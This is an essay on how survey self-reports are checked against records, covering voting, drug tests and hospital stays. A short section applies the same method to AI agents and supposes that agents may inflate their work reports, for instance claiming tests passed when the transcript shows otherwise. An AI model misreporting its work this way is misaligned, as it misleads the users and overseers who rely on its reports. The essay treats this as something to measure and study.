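# Checking Self-Reports Against Records: What Human Surveys and Audits Teach About AI Accounts of Their Own Behavior

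## Checking what people say against records

Survey researchers rely on self-reports, which are people's own statements about what they did, such as whether they voted, how often they saw a doctor or what they earned last year. Many self-reports can be checked against an outside record, called the criterion record, such as a voter file, hospital archive or tax return. Researchers have used such records to find out how accurate self-reports are since at least the 1930s. A study that compares the criterion record with the self-reports of the same individuals is called a record check. AI systems now give self-reports too, when they tell users what work they have done, and the software that runs them usually keeps a log that researchers can compare with those reports.

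The best-known early record check took place in Denver in the spring of 1949. The survey team drew 1,349 names from the city directory and got usable interviews with 920 people. Interviewers asked whether they had registered and voted in a series of elections, whether they had given to the Community Chest (a joint charity appeal), and whether they had a library card, a driver's license, a car and a telephone. They also asked people's ages and whether they owned or rented their homes. Hugh Parry and Helen Crossley compared the answers with official records, such as the voter registration and driver's license files, and published the results in 1950. The figures below come from *Isolation, Measurement, and Control of Interviewer Effect* (1953), a study of interviewing errors by the National Opinion Research Center (NORC) at the University of Chicago.

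| Question | Answers that disagreed with the record |
|---|---|
| Has a telephone | 2% |
| Owns a car | 3% |
| Owns or rents home | 4% |
| Age, against driver's license files | 8% |
| Has a library card | about 10% |
| Has a driver's license | about 10% |
| Age, against voter registration (men only) | 17% |
| Voted in a particular election | about 14% to 25%, depending on the election |
| Gave to the Community Chest | about 40% |

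Nearly everyone answered correctly about the telephone and the house. The answers in the last two rows look far less accurate, but NORC warned readers not to rely fully on those rows because it had doubts about the voting and charity records themselves.

Some of the error probably came from the interviewers. The 45 interviewers were divided equally among five sectors of the city, and each had a random share of their sector's respondents, so large differences in their error rates would suggest that the interviewers contributed to the errors. A direct test found no significant differences. But interviewers who collected many wrong answers on one question tended to do so on others (the median correlation was 0.39), and inexperienced interviewers did worse than experienced ones. Below, "self-report" means the answer as someone wrote it down.

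A record check also needs a question whose true answer exists outside the respondent's head. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, distinguished factual questions from others on the grounds that a researcher could, at least in theory, get each person's true answer from another source. Some factual questions still can't be checked against records because they are about private behavior that left none.

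### Net bias and gross error

For a yes-or-no question, a record check sorts every respondent into one of four cells. Suppose researchers interview 1,000 people, of whom 600 voted according to the record. Of those 600, 570 say they voted and 30 say they did not. Of the 400 non-voters, 300 say they did not vote and 100 say they did.

| | Record: voted | Record: did not vote | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
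| Says "I voted" | 570 | 100 | 670 |
| Says "I did not vote" | 30 | 300 | 330 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The 100 people at top right overreported, meaning they reported an act that the record does not show. The 30 at bottom left underreported.

- The reported rate is (570 + 100) / 1,000 = 67%, and the recorded rate is 60%. The difference, 7 percentage points, is the net bias.
- The share of all individuals whose report and record disagree is (100 + 30) / 1,000 = 13%. This is the gross error.

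The two figures treat the 30 underreports differently. In the net bias, they cancel 30 of the 100 overreports and leave 70. The gross error counts everybody who was wrong. If *O* is the share of all respondents who overreport and *U* the share who underreport, net bias is *O* − *U* and gross error is *O* + *U*, and the two have the same size only when all the mistakes are in the same direction. If 100 voters denied voting and 100 non-voters claimed a vote, the survey would give the correct turnout of 60%, with no net bias, even though 200 of the 1,000 respondents were wrong. That survey would be good enough for estimating turnout but not for finding out which kinds of people vote, because it would put those 200 people in the wrong group.

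NORC made the same distinction in 1953, with interviewers' distortions in mind. It noted that net figures are much more common than gross ones partly because researchers can get official totals far more easily than individuals' records. Comparing totals can also overstate false reporting. Ansolabehere and Hersh (2012), in *Validation*, give the example of 2008, when 78% of respondents reported voting and about 57% of people did. Some of that 21-point gap may have arisen because the survey reached a disproportionate number of voters. A record check avoids this problem by comparing each person's answer only with that person's own record.

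The overreporting rate also depends on the group used as the base. The 100 overreporters in the example are 10% of the sample, 25% of the non-voters and 15% of those who say they voted. Ansolabehere and Hersh use non-voters as the base when they note that, in the national election study's record checks of the 1970s and 1980s, about 20% to 30% of non-voters claimed to have voted. Hanmer, Banks and White, who ran their own check of reported votes on a national sample, use all respondents as the base and put overreporters at typically 8% to 14%. The invented survey above falls inside both ranges, even though the second sounds much milder.

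Net bias also depends on how common the behavior is. If turnout in the example rises to 90% and the error rates stay the same (25% of non-voters claim a vote, 5% of voters deny one), then 855 voters and 25 non-voters out of 1,000 people report voting. That makes 88%, so the survey understates turnout by two points. People are no more truthful than before, but there are fewer non-voters to overreport. The direction of the net bias alone is therefore weak evidence about anyone's motives.

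The same problem arises with amounts such as wages, where researchers often use a correlation instead of the four cells. In St. Paul in 1941–42, Keating, Paterson and Stone interviewed 236 registered unemployed people about their past jobs and asked the former employers for the same information. For jobs in the past year, reported and verified weekly wages correlated at 0.90 for men and 0.93 for women. NORC, which lists the study, points out that correlations this high do not rule out large constant errors. If every worker had overstated their wages by exactly five dollars a week, the correlation would have been 1. In *Response Effects in Surveys*, Sudman and Bradburn (1974) describe an observed answer as the true answer plus the effects of whatever came between the question and the reply. They add that psychometricians ordinarily assume such errors average out to zero. This assumes there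 is no net bias, which is one of the things a record check is supposed to test.

### Why report and record disagree

The arithmetic doesn't show why a person ended up in the wrong cell. Researchers have three main explanations, and each predicts errors in different places.

One explanation for the mismatches is that people knowingly misreport. Holbrook and Krosnick, in *Social Desirability Bias in Voter Turnout Reports*, describe the usual account of voting, in which some people who didn't vote say they did because they would be embarrassed to admit otherwise. Error that makes the speaker look better is called social-desirability bias. If it explains most mismatches, people should overreport creditable acts, underreport discreditable ones and make few errors where nothing is at stake. They should also be more accurate when they can answer in secret. In Denver, people did overreport voting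 and having library cards, but I think a wartime survey in NORC's list is better evidence for this explanation.

 Staff of the Office of War Information questioned 243 people who had cashed in war bonds within days of the interview, and 17% of them denied having cashed any. Few people forget such a thing in days. Denial also rose with income, from 1% of the respondents classed as poor to 25% of the average and 43% of those above average, and it is hard to see why memory would fail along those lines. Perhaps the better-off had less of an excuse for cashing bonds in the middle of a war. (Everyone in this sample had a bond record, so the design could reveal denials but no false claims. Health surveys that start from medical records, as some of those by NCHS, the US National Center for Health Statistics, did, have the same limit.)

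People may also misremember. In that case, errors should appear even on harmless questions, be more common for events that are older or matter less, and run in both directions. In 1938 Jenkins and Corbin asked 70 regular customers of a grocery store in Ithaca, New York, which brand they had last bought in each of 13 product classes, and compared the answers with the store's sales slips. Agreement averaged 77.5% and ranged from 62% to 100%, though few customers are likely to have lied about their groceries.

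However, errors in both directions don't always cancel out. Suppose that 100 people in 1,000 did something and that one person in ten, chosen at random, answers incorrectly. Then 90 people falsely claim the act and 10 falsely deny it, so the survey rate is 18% instead of 10%, even if nobody was trying to impress. Memory errors can also lean one way, for instance when a regular voter forgets missing one election and remembers only their habit of voting.

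The remaining possibility is that the respondent was right and the record was wrong or belonged to somebody else. If so, mismatches should be more common in badly kept files and among people who are hard to find in them, and the mismatch rate should change when the researcher uses a different file. In Denver, 92% of answers about age were correct by the license files and 83% by the voter registration files. The second figure covers only men, so the comparison is loose, but a nine-point difference on a question as simple as age suggests that at least one of the files had errors. In voting studies, a truthful voter whom the researcher fails to find in the file looks the same as an overreporter. *The Quality of Government Records and Over-estimation of Registration and Turnout*, a working paper on the 2008 American National Election Studies panel, examines this possibility.

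Pew Research Center's *A Voter Validation Experiment* shows how hard it can be to check self-reports against records. Pew searched Philadelphia's voter list for survey respondents who said they were registered and gave a name and address, and found 86% of them. The other 14% may have wrongly said they were registered, or the search may have missed them. The list itself was also unreliable. In 1999 it held 985,912 names, equal to 93% of the city's voting-age residents, although only 70% of the survey's respondents said they were registered. Pew multiplied the two survey figures (0.70 × 0.86 ≈ 0.60) and suggested that true registration was around 60%. That estimate counts everyone the search did not find as unregistered, so the true figure was higher if some of them were on the list.

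All three explanations can apply to a single answer. In Sudman and Bradburn's example, a respondent asked about total income may leave out gambling winnings on purpose, forget a stock dividend, count money that arrived in a different year, and then inflate the sum to impress the interviewer. Some errors fit none of the three very well, such as leaving out a gift from a relative because the respondent does not think of it as income.

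The Denver results fit every explanation, so they can't distinguish between them. Answers matched the records well for telephone and home ownership, where a false answer would do little to make people look good (except perhaps about the home), where they had nothing to recall, and where NORC had no complaint about the records. Answers matched worst for voting and charitable gifts, which make people look good, happened in the past, and were checked against records that NORC distrusted. To separate the explanations, a researcher has to vary one of these conditions while holding the others constant.

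### The same comparison for AI agents

Here, an agent is an AI model that carries out a task by calling tools such as file readers and command lines. The software around it stores a transcript of the agent's messages, its tool calls and their results. At the end, the agent gives the user a work report describing what it did and achieved. If a user asks an agent to repair a program, for example, the agent may report that all the tests passed, and the transcript shows whether it ran them and what the results were. The work report is the self-report and the transcript is the criterion record, so the same four cells apply, depending on whether the agent claims a step and whether the transcript contains it. Matching is easier than with voters because each transcript belongs to a known run and doesn't have to be found by name and address. The explanations for people's errors fit agents less well.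 A long task can push early results out of the text that the model can still read, which resembles forgetting. Training that rewards successful-sounding reports could lead agents to err in their own favor, whether or not the model has anything like a person's embarrassment.

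## The view that people misreport to look good

On this view, people who answer wrongly about voting or drugs usually know the right answer and give a different one because the truth would embarrass them. Sudman and Bradburn treat the wish to present oneself well as a source of error separate from faulty memory and misunderstanding the question. Respondents may be hiding the truth from someone other than the interviewer, as in their income example, where a man may be concealing gambling winnings from his family.

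Ansolabehere and Hersh call this the dominant explanation of overreported voting, and they take their statement of it from Bernstein, Chadha and Montjoy (2001). In that account, nonvoters under the most pressure to vote are the most likely to say they voted.

The view predicts that errors will lean toward answers that make people look good, and that they will become more common as questions become more sensitive. The pressure account also predicts that, among people who broke a norm, those who care about it most will misreport most. For example, a nonvoter who thinks every good citizen votes has a strong reason to lie about staying at home, while one who thinks voting is pointless has none. People who kept to the norm have nothing to hide and should answer accurately. *Sensitive questions in surveys*, a 2007 review by Tourangeau and Yan, supports this last point, concluding that the amount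 of misreporting depends on whether respondents have anything embarrassing to report, as well as on the design of the survey.

### Votes, bankruptcies and drunken driving

The Denver survey asked mostly about things that make people look good or hardly matter to them. In 1976 Locander, Sudman and Bradburn published a record check that also covered things people would rather hide. As in Denver, respondents overreported acts that made them look good, such as voting. They also underreported bankruptcy and drunken driving charges.

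The two kinds of error together support this view better than either would alone. People who tend to say yes to any question would overreport both votes and drunken-driving charges, and people with poor memories would forget some of each. People who want to look good would report too many votes and too few charges.

Some underreports of bankruptcy may be accidental, though. Bankruptcies are rare, so researchers usually have to sample from court files to find enough of them. Everyone in such a sample has been bankrupt, so this one-sided record check, like the war-bond survey, can detect only false denials. If 5% of respondents ticked the wrong box by accident, the results would show 5% underreporting and no overreporting, the same pattern concealment would produce.

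*Response errors in sensitive topics surveys* (Marquis, Duan and colleagues, 1981), an early review of published measurement studies, concluded that answers on sensitive topics were very unreliable but that their average bias was about zero. This challenges the view that people misreport to look good, since carelessness or forgetting could produce the same pattern. But an average of zero can also come from combining studies in which people overclaim with studies in which they deny, and the people in each study could still be misreporting to look good.

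Respondents differ in what embarrasses them, so it is also hard to establish which questions are sensitive. For *Question Threat and Response Bias* (1978), Bradburn, Sudman and colleagues asked respondents how uneasy questions about an activity would make most people. Those who answered "very uneasy" were less likely to say they had ever engaged in the activity. Some may have been concealing it, while others may have avoided it because they found it shameful, and only records could show who did which.

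### Nonvoters who claimed a vote

Ansolabehere and Hersh had such records for a very large sample. They used the 2008 Cooperative Congressional Election Study, an online survey, and hired Catalist, a company that sells voter data to the Democratic Party, unions and left-of-center groups. The survey firm gave Catalist each respondent's name, address, gender and birth year, and Catalist looked each person up in its national voter database. This was the first check of reported voting against records to cover all fifty states, although Virginia does not let out-of-state organizations see who voted.

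Of the 26,181 respondents with both an answer and a record, 84.3% reported voting and 68.5% had voted according to the files. Nearly all the errors were overreports. Among people with a recorded vote, 99.1% reported it. Among those without one, 52.0% claimed to have voted, compared with 25% to 28% in the national election study's checks of three presidential elections in the 1980s. Overreporters made up about 16.4% of the whole sample and underreporters about 0.6%, so the net bias (15.8 points) and the gross error (17.0%) were almost the same.

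Ansolabehere and Hersh used data from the 6,380 nonvoters with complete records to estimate how each trait changed the chance of falsely claiming to have voted, holding the other traits constant.

- Each step up a five-category education scale added about 7 percentage points, or 28 points from bottom to top.
- Strong partisans were about 20 points more likely to claim a vote than pure independents.
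- Each step on the scale of political interest added 15.5 points, the largest effect per step of any trait in the model.
- Higher income and frequent churchgoing also raised the rate, and men were 14.5 points more likely than women to make a false claim.

Most of these traits had similar effects in the 1980s data, which came from face-to-face interviews and paper records, although the gender difference did not appear there. *The Accuracy and Value of Voter Validation in National Surveys* (Miller, Kalmbach and colleagues, 2021) compared a thirty-year panel with two surveys from 2016. Political interest, engagement and partisanship predicted overreporting in all three. In the long panel, which had data on upbringing, the way parents had socialized their children also predicted it. This fits the view that people misreport to look good, since those who learned at home that voting matters would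 be expected to feel bad about not voting.

In the 2008 survey, Black nonvoters were not noticeably more likely than white nonvoters to claim they had voted. This result fits the pressure account less well. Some researchers had argued that Black Americans overreport more than white Americans because they have felt a special duty to vote since the civil rights movement. That pressure ought to have been high in the year Barack Obama first ran for president.

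Memory could also explain the false claimants' profile, because educated, interested partisans vote more often than others and may answer from habit even when they skipped an election. Ansolabehere and Hersh doubt that this happened often, since 98% of the post-election interviews took place within two weeks of a presidential election. The false claimants also followed politics closely, so they probably knew an election was on.

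They then compared answers on voting with answers on other items in the same files. If people had clicked through the survey carelessly, or if Catalist had often found the wrong person, errors should have appeared in every item.

| What the record showed | Gave a different answer |
|---|---|
| Voted | 0.9% |
| Did not vote | 52.0% |
| Registered | 2.3% |
| Not registered | 64.2% |
| Registered as a Democrat | 5.4% |
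| Registered as a Republican | 6.7% |
| Registered as an independent or with a third party | 26.1% |
| Black | 4.9% |
| White | 5.7% |
| Voted early or by mail | 3.9% |
| Voted at the polls on Election Day | about 15% |

The two largest figures are for people who could make themselves look better by answering falsely. For most other groups the rate was around 5%, and Ansolabehere and Hersh suggest that bad records or careless answers might explain a general misreporting rate of 5% to 10%. The traits that predicted false claims of voting also predicted false claims of registration, but they mostly did not predict errors about party or voting method in the same way. More educated people, for instance, were slightly less likely to misreport their party.

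The table is better evidence against careless answers than against failed searches, because party and race could only be compared for people Catalist had found. (When Ansolabehere and Hersh left out everyone it had not found, education, income, political interest and partisanship still predicted false claims of voting.)

### How false claims distort the study of turnout

People who falsely claim to have voted resemble real voters, which is a problem for anyone who uses surveys to find out why people vote. In the 2008 survey, people who said they had voted were 22 percentage points more likely to have a bachelor's degree than people who said they had not. When Ansolabehere and Hersh sorted the same people by the voter files, the difference was only 10 points.

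A short calculation shows why the gap shrank so much. About 48% of the nonvoters admitted that they had not voted, and the other 52% claimed that they had. If the false claimants held degrees at the same rate as real voters, and the admitted nonvoters at a rate 22 points lower, the average difference between voters and all nonvoters would be 0.48 × 22, or about 10.6 points. That is close to the 10 points they found, which suggests that the false claimants were about as well educated as real voters.

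Sorting people by their answers counts all these educated nonvoters as voters. The remaining "nonvoters" are unusually uneducated and uninterested, so education seems to matter more for turnout than it does. Men also appeared to vote more than women in the survey answers, while the records showed the reverse. In a statistical model of turnout, personal traits such as education and income explained only a little over half as much of the variation in recorded votes as in reported ones. Adding more respondents wouldn't fix this, because the errors depend on the traits the researcher is studying.

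### Drug use and chemical tests

No public record lists who has taken cocaine, so researchers check answers about drug use against hair, urine or saliva tests. One of the first such checks on a community sample, by Fendrich and colleagues in Chicago, found considerably more recent cocaine and heroin use in hair than respondents had reported. According to the review *Sources of Error in Substance Use Prevalence Surveys*, a follow-up survey with hair, saliva and urine tests also found more cocaine and heroin use than people reported, but less marijuana use. The review attributes the marijuana result to the limits of hair testing, though people may also have been less ashamed of using marijuana.

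Results for young people in the US government's national drug survey look more reassuring. Researchers compared answers about marijuana and cocaine with urine tests and concluded that most respondents aged 12 to 25 had accurately reported whether they had recently used either drug. But most people that age had probably used neither, so they could answer accurately without admitting anything. If 10% of a sample had used a drug and all of them denied it, 90% of the answers would still be correct.

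A better measure of concealment is the share of people testing positive who deny use. Tourangeau and Yan report that 30% to 70% of clinically confirmed users underreport. A more recent study, *Comparison of Self-Reported Substance Use with Outcomes of Urine Testing*, followed men who have sex with men in Africa. At 57 visits, the men answered the drug questions and tested positive for drugs, and at 38 of those visits (67%) they reported no drug use. Counted by person, the figure is 38 of 49 (78%), which seems to include men who admitted drug use at one visit and denied it at another. Those who tested positive for drugs failed to report use more often than those who tested positive for alcohol, as the view predicts if drugs carry more stigma.

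People at a music festival were much more open about drug use. *Recreational Drug Use at a Music Festival* surveyed 249 people and tested their hair. The last column, calculated from the published counts, shows what share of those who tested positive denied use.

| Drug | Reported use | Reported use but tested negative | Tested positive | Tested positive but denied use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannabis | 224 | 177 | 52 | 5 (10%) |
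| MDMA | 193 | 138 | 60 | 5 (8%) |
| Cocaine | 141 | 88 | 61 | 8 (13%) |
| Ketamine | 138 | 91 | 57 | 10 (18%) |
| Methamphetamine | 59 | 58 | 1 | 0 |

Because 224 of 249 people admitted using cannabis, there can't have been much shame in it. The contrast with the African study fits Tourangeau and Yan's conclusion that misreporting is largely situational, although the two studies also used different tests and questions. Another hair study, *Substance use assessment*, falls between them. Its percentages imply a sample of 75, in which 7 of the 18 people who tested positive for MDMA denied using MDMA (39%), and 7 of the 32 who tested positive for cannabis denied using cannabis (22%).

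For younger adolescents, *A prospective investigation of youth alcohol experimentation and reward responsivity* cites hair tests on an at-risk subsample of the ABCD study, a large US project on adolescent development, in which 11% tested positive after reporting no substance use. Because that is a share of everyone tested, it doesn't show what share of those who tested positive had denied use. It would be nearly all of them if 12% had tested positive in total, but only about a quarter if 40% had. Those who tested negative reported more sipping of alcohol than those who tested positive, perhaps because some children hid all their use, including sipping.

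*Assessment of rates of recanting and hair testing as a biological measure* found a similar pattern in a general-population sample of young people. Those who recanted, meaning they denied drug use they had admitted in an earlier interview, were also less likely to report other substance use, antisocial behavior and depressive symptoms. A general habit of hiding bad news would explain this, but so would a false earlier admission, made as a joke or by mistake, because those respondents might really have had less to report.

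### When a positive test and a denial can both be right

A test detects a drug only for a limited time, called its detection window. Urine usually shows cocaine use for a few days. Hair grows about a centimeter a month, so the three centimeters nearest the scalp cover roughly three months. If a survey asks about the past month and the hair test covers three, someone who stopped six weeks ago can truthfully deny use and still test positive. The African urine study did not have this problem, because it asked about the previous six months or year and the test covered a much shorter period. (Some medicines can also turn a urine test positive, codeine for example.)

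The laboratory also has to choose a cut-off, the concentration above which it calls a sample positive. A lower cut-off catches more light users, but also more people who never took the drug, because smoke or powder can settle on their hair. To guard against this, laboratories can look for substances that the body makes when it breaks the drug down. For cannabis the usual one is THC-COOH, but it is hard to detect because very little of it gets into hair. Among the festival-goers its average concentration was 0.0029 nanograms per milligram, about 170 times lower than that of THC, the drug itself.

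When few people use a drug, even a few contaminated samples can make denial look common. Suppose 50 people in 1,000 used cocaine, everyone answers truthfully, and the hair test detects 40 of the 50 users. If contamination gives 2% of the other 950 people a positive result, that adds 19 positives. Those 19 people deny use, so the apparent rate of denial among the 59 who test positive is 32%.

Adulterated drugs could have a similar effect. Some of the ten festival-goers who denied using ketamine and tested positive may have swallowed it in a pill sold as something else.

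Hair tests also miss a lot of real use, as the festival table shows. The Swiss cohort study *How do substance and polysubstance use trajectories differ by sexual attraction* notes that hair reliably shows THC only after frequent or heavy use. The researchers who studied recanting judged hair an unreliable measure for general populations because drug purity and metabolism vary so much. Missed use hides some false denials but doesn't make honest people look like liars. The share of all users who deny use could therefore be higher or lower than the share among those who test positive, depending on whether light users are more or less willing than heavy users to admit it.

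These problems weaken some drug studies much more than others. A positive urine test is fairly strong evidence that a denial was false when the question covers a longer period than the test, particularly if the laboratory looks for a breakdown product. A weak trace in hair is poor evidence that someone lied about never having used the drug. Researchers can avoid chemical tests by using official files. Van der Heijden, van Gils and colleagues, for example, interviewed people whom the authorities had already identified as committing social security fraud, without telling them that the researchers knew.

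### Lying and self-deception

Even when an answer is certainly false and flattering, the person may believe it. A nonvoter who claims to have voted may be lying, or may have deceived themselves into believing it because they prefer to see themselves as a voter. A record check can't separate the two, because either way the person reports a vote that the records don't show. Ansolabehere and Hersh describe the same respondents both ways, as people who "lie" about their participation and elsewhere as nonvoters who "like to think of themselves as voters".

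Some of their data fit the second description rather well. About a quarter of people registered as independents or with a third party said they were registered as Democrats or Republicans. The strongest predictor of this error was how partisan they felt, with each step on the four-point partisanship scale raising the chance by 23 percentage points. These people had no obvious reason to think the answer would impress anyone. They probably named the party they identified with and gave little thought to their actual registration, and some nonvoters may have answered the voting question in the same way.

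People who falsely claimed to have voted also gave details. About 60% of those who named a method of voting said they had gone to the polls, the same share as among real voters. The false claimants may have been describing what they usually do or making up a plausible story.

Respondents to the 2008 survey answered online, with no interviewer to impress, yet they made false claims at about twice the rate of people interviewed face to face in the 1980s. This could point to self-deception, but it doesn't settle the matter. Ansolabehere and Hersh suggest that online surveys may attract people who know more about politics, who are more inclined to overclaim. The survey firm also knew the respondents' names and addresses, so they were hardly anonymous.

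Self-deception is less plausible for drug use. A person may be vague about how often they have used cocaine, but someone who used it three days ago and reports no drug use in six months probably doesn't believe that answer. Greater privacy or the threat of a check should usually change a liar's answer more than a self-deceiver's, although the threat of a check might make a self-deceiver think harder about what they did.

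## The view that people misremember

People can also give wrong answers in good faith, because they have forgotten an event, misdated it or misunderstood the question. The best evidence for this view is that errors are common even on subjects people have little reason to lie about, such as hospital stays, house repairs and visits to the doctor. These errors depend on how long ago the event happened and how much it mattered at the time. People who answer questions about voting or drugs have the same kind of memory, so some of their errors must be honest too, and on this view most of them are.

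### Hospital stays

In 1959 the Survey Research Center at the University of Michigan sampled people from hospital records and interviewed their households. According to the study's report, which the government reissued in 1965 and the CDC keeps online, interviewers asked about hospital stays of a night or longer during the past twelve months, and then about the month of admission, the length of each stay and the diagnosis.

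Respondents left out 10% of the recorded hospital stays. According to the National Center for Health Statistics' *Computer Simulation of Hospital Discharges* (1966), omissions rose with the time since discharge, fell with the length of the stay, and were more common for embarrassing or threatening illnesses. Respondents left out only 3% of deliveries. They also remembered their own stays better than their relatives'. Sudman and Bradburn report that respondents omitted 7% of their own stays and 14% of those of other people in the household.

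The simulation needed the probability that someone would fail to mention a stay, so its designers fitted smooth curves to the Michigan results and other survey data. The table gives some of these fitted estimates, which exclude deliveries.

| Weeks from discharge to interview | One-day stay | 2–4 days | 5 days or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 7% | 4% | 1% |
| 13–16 | 22% | 7% | 5% |
| 25–28 | 28% | 11% | 8% |
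| 37–40 | 30% | 22% | 10% |
| 45–48 | 32% | 33% | 11% |
| 49–52 | 32% | 39% | 46% |

Most of the table looks like ordinary forgetting. People forget one-day hospital stays within a few months and remember long ones for most of a year. Forgetting doesn't explain the bottom right-hand figure, because people don't suddenly forget a week in hospital between the 48th and 49th weeks after it. These respondents probably remembered the stay but thought it had happened more than a year ago, so they didn't mention it.

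The sample contained only stays from the past year, so misdating could move a stay out of the period but not into it. Marquis later criticized hospital record checks for being one-sided in this way. The dates people gave suggest that they erred in both directions. Respondents named the right month of admission for 82% of stays, a later month for 11% and an earlier one for 7%.

Better questions recovered some of the missing stays. The National Center for Health Statistics' *Comparison of Hospitalization Reporting in three survey procedures* (1963) describes an experiment in Detroit, again with people known to have been in hospital. Respondents omitted 17% of stays in the standard interview and 16% on a form they filled in themselves. These rates are higher than in 1959 partly because the sample excluded people whose only stays were for normal deliveries. A revised interview with more probing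 questions, followed by a mail-back form, reduced omissions to 9%. The mail-back form alone recovered 30% of the stays that respondents had not mentioned to the interviewer.

The Detroit researchers concluded that many "forgotten" stays were still in memory and that respondents hadn't tried hard enough to recall them. This lack of effort is neither dishonesty nor quite forgetting. It does not explain the one-day stays, which respondents reported about equally badly under all three procedures.

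### Telescoping

People often remember an event as more recent than it was, an error that survey researchers call telescoping. For example, someone asked about doctor visits in the past week might report a real visit from three weeks ago.

Sudman and Bradburn illustrate the effect with an invented household that buys milk 16 times in four weeks and four times just before that period. When asked about the four weeks, the household reports all 20 purchases, which is 25% too many. When asked about only the most recent week, it reports seven purchases instead of five, which is 40% too many. Asking about a shorter period reduces forgetting but makes telescoping errors proportionally larger.

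Sudman and Bradburn suggest that the errors lean toward the present because respondents want to do what the interviewer asks and, when in doubt, would rather give too much information than too little. They compare this with crop surveys in which workers counted plants on an unclear boundary as inside the plot. The Detroit researchers thought that doubtful respondents did the opposite and left a stay out, but their evidence came from samples in which that was the only boundary error they could easily see.

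Sudman and Bradburn combined forgetting and telescoping in one formula. For a recall period of length *t*, the ratio of reported to actual events is

*a* · *e*^(−*b*₁*t*) × (1 + log₁₀(*b*₂*t*) / *t*).

The first part is the share of events that people report, which shrinks over time at a rate set by *b*₁. The second part adds events from outside the period, and *b*₂ sets how many. The constant *a* covers failures unrelated to time. It falls below 1 if respondents would rather not mention something, such as buying alcohol, or never knew about it. In a study that checked household purchases against a department store chain's records, *a* was 0.9 for furniture but 0.5 for car supplies and servicing. The respondents were mainly housewives, whose husbands had often bought the car supplies without telling them.

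For groceries, Sudman and Bradburn suggest *a* = 1, *b*₁ = 0.10 and *b*₂ = 4, with time in weeks. People would then report about 45% too many purchases when asked about one week, and 19% too many when asked about two. At three weeks the total would be almost exactly right, because forgotten purchases and misdated ones would cancel out. The total would be 13% too low at four weeks and too low by nearly half at eight.

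John Neter and Joseph Waksberg measured telescoping in a US Census Bureau experiment on home repairs, published in 1964. They used a bounded interview, in which an earlier interview fixes the start of the period. At the second visit, the interviewer has a list of the repairs reported at the first and can tell when the respondent reports one again. The difference between bounded and unbounded answers shows how many earlier repairs people had moved into the period.

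Sudman and Bradburn's estimates from these data imply that, over one month, people in unbounded interviews reported about 60% more repairs costing under $100 than people in bounded ones, and about 54% more of the expensive repairs. Forgetting affected only the small jobs. When Neter and Waksberg lengthened the period from one month to three, people reported far fewer small repairs per month but almost as many large ones. Sudman and Bradburn think people remember large jobs because seeing the new kitchen or roof reminds them of the work.

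Bounding doesn't help people who have forgotten a repair altogether. Prompts such as lists and pictures do help them, but may also remind them of events from before the period. Personal records such as receipts and checkbooks carry dates, so they help people leave those events out. Across the studies that Sudman and Bradburn reviewed, prompts raised the number of reported events by about 10%, and using personal records lowered it by about 10%.

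### Rare events and routine ones

Samuel Zuvekas and Gary Olin compared several kinds of medical care in the same people. They matched Medicare claims to what households reported for 2001–2003 in the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, a large US household survey of health care. Their data covered 4,045 person-years for participants in Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for older Americans.

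Reports and claims agreed 96% of the time on whether a person had been a hospital inpatient. Most people are not in hospital in a given year, so much of that agreement would arise by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.89. *Measuring Resource Utilization*, a systematic review, gives lower kappas from the same study for emergency visits (0.76) and office visits (0.55). Households underreported emergency visits by a third and office visits by 19%.

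A hospital stay disrupts a person's life, lasts for days and rarely happens twice in a year, while office visits resemble each other and run together after a few months. Someone who has seen the same doctor six times probably estimates the number from a rate such as "about every two months" instead of recalling each visit. *Concordance between Self-Reports and Medicare Claims* followed people in a program for managing chronic disease. At the start, only 9% reported the number of physician visits shown in their claims, and 36% came within one visit. They reported an average of 4.3 visits, against 5.4 in the claims. This shortfall of about 20% is close to what Zuvekas and Olin found for office visits, but it doesn't show how few people reported the right number.

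How often people fail to report a visit also depends on the reason for it. In one National Health Survey study that Sudman and Bradburn describe, respondents omitted about 10% of visits for chronic ailments but 36% of all visits, which included check-ups and visits for short-term infections.

Forgetting explains the unreported emergency visits less well. A trip to the emergency department should be harder to forget than a routine appointment, yet households failed to report a larger share of emergency visits. Some people may have remembered the visit but put it in the wrong category, either because they counted a visit that ended in admission as part of the hospital stay or because they didn't think of urgent treatment as an emergency visit.

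People can overreport their health care as well as underreport it. In *Self-Report of Healthcare Utilization among Community-Dwelling Older Persons*, older people's answers about hospital admissions agreed with their medical records 87% of the time, and participants slightly overreported their use of care. Forgetting some events and misdating others would produce mixed results like these, with the balance depending on the question.

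### Remembering the wrong election

Unlike forgetting, source confusion can explain why people report votes they never cast. It means remembering something real but attaching it to the wrong occasion or origin. A regular voter who missed the last election may clearly remember standing in line at the local school two years earlier and confuse the two elections. Or they may remember deciding to vote after work and think they did.

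Memory errors of this kind would mostly produce overreporting, even if nobody cared what the interviewer thought. Regular voters who skip an election can confuse it with the many in which they voted, and so wrongly report voting. People who rarely vote have few such memories to confuse, and if they did vote this time, the occasion was unusual enough to remember.

If source confusion caused all the false claims in the 2008 survey, however, about one respondent in six skipped a presidential election and soon came to believe they had voted in it. I doubt that so many people mistook an election from years before for one they had just missed. It is more plausible that they had recently intended to vote and mistook that intention for having voted, especially if they had followed the campaign and chosen a candidate.

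Voter files offer one way to check this, because they usually cover earlier elections too. If source confusion is the main cause of false claims, most people who wrongly say they voted should have voted in some of those earlier elections. People with no recorded votes, if they are misremembering, could only be confusing an intention to vote with having voted.

### Misunderstanding the question

Some people give wrong answers because they know what happened but don't know what the researcher would call it. In the United States, for example, many people know they have health insurance but aren't sure what kind.

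In *Validation of Two Federal Health Insurance Survey Modules*, Pascale, Fertig and Call sampled Minnesota households from one large insurer's files. In the spring of 2015 they randomly assigned the households to the insurance questions from either of two federal surveys, the Current Population Survey (CPS) or the American Community Survey (ACS). They then matched 3,823 people in 2,306 households to the insurer's enrollment records. The questions they analyzed concerned coverage on the day of the interview, so respondents did not have to recall the previous year's coverage.

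People still made mistakes, more often by naming the wrong type of coverage than by saying they had none. They reported private insurance more accurately than public insurance. The CPS questions overestimated the share of people without insurance by 1.9 percentage points and the ACS questions by 3.5. Some people might hide that they are on a public program out of embarrassment, but the insurance system gives them other reasons to report their coverage incorrectly.

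- A common rule of thumb is that the government pays for public insurance and individuals or employers pay for private insurance. But some public programs charge a monthly premium, and some private plans cost the enrollee nothing because the government pays the full premium.
- The government website for buying private insurance also enrolls people in public programs. Someone who goes there expecting to buy a private plan may qualify for a public one instead.
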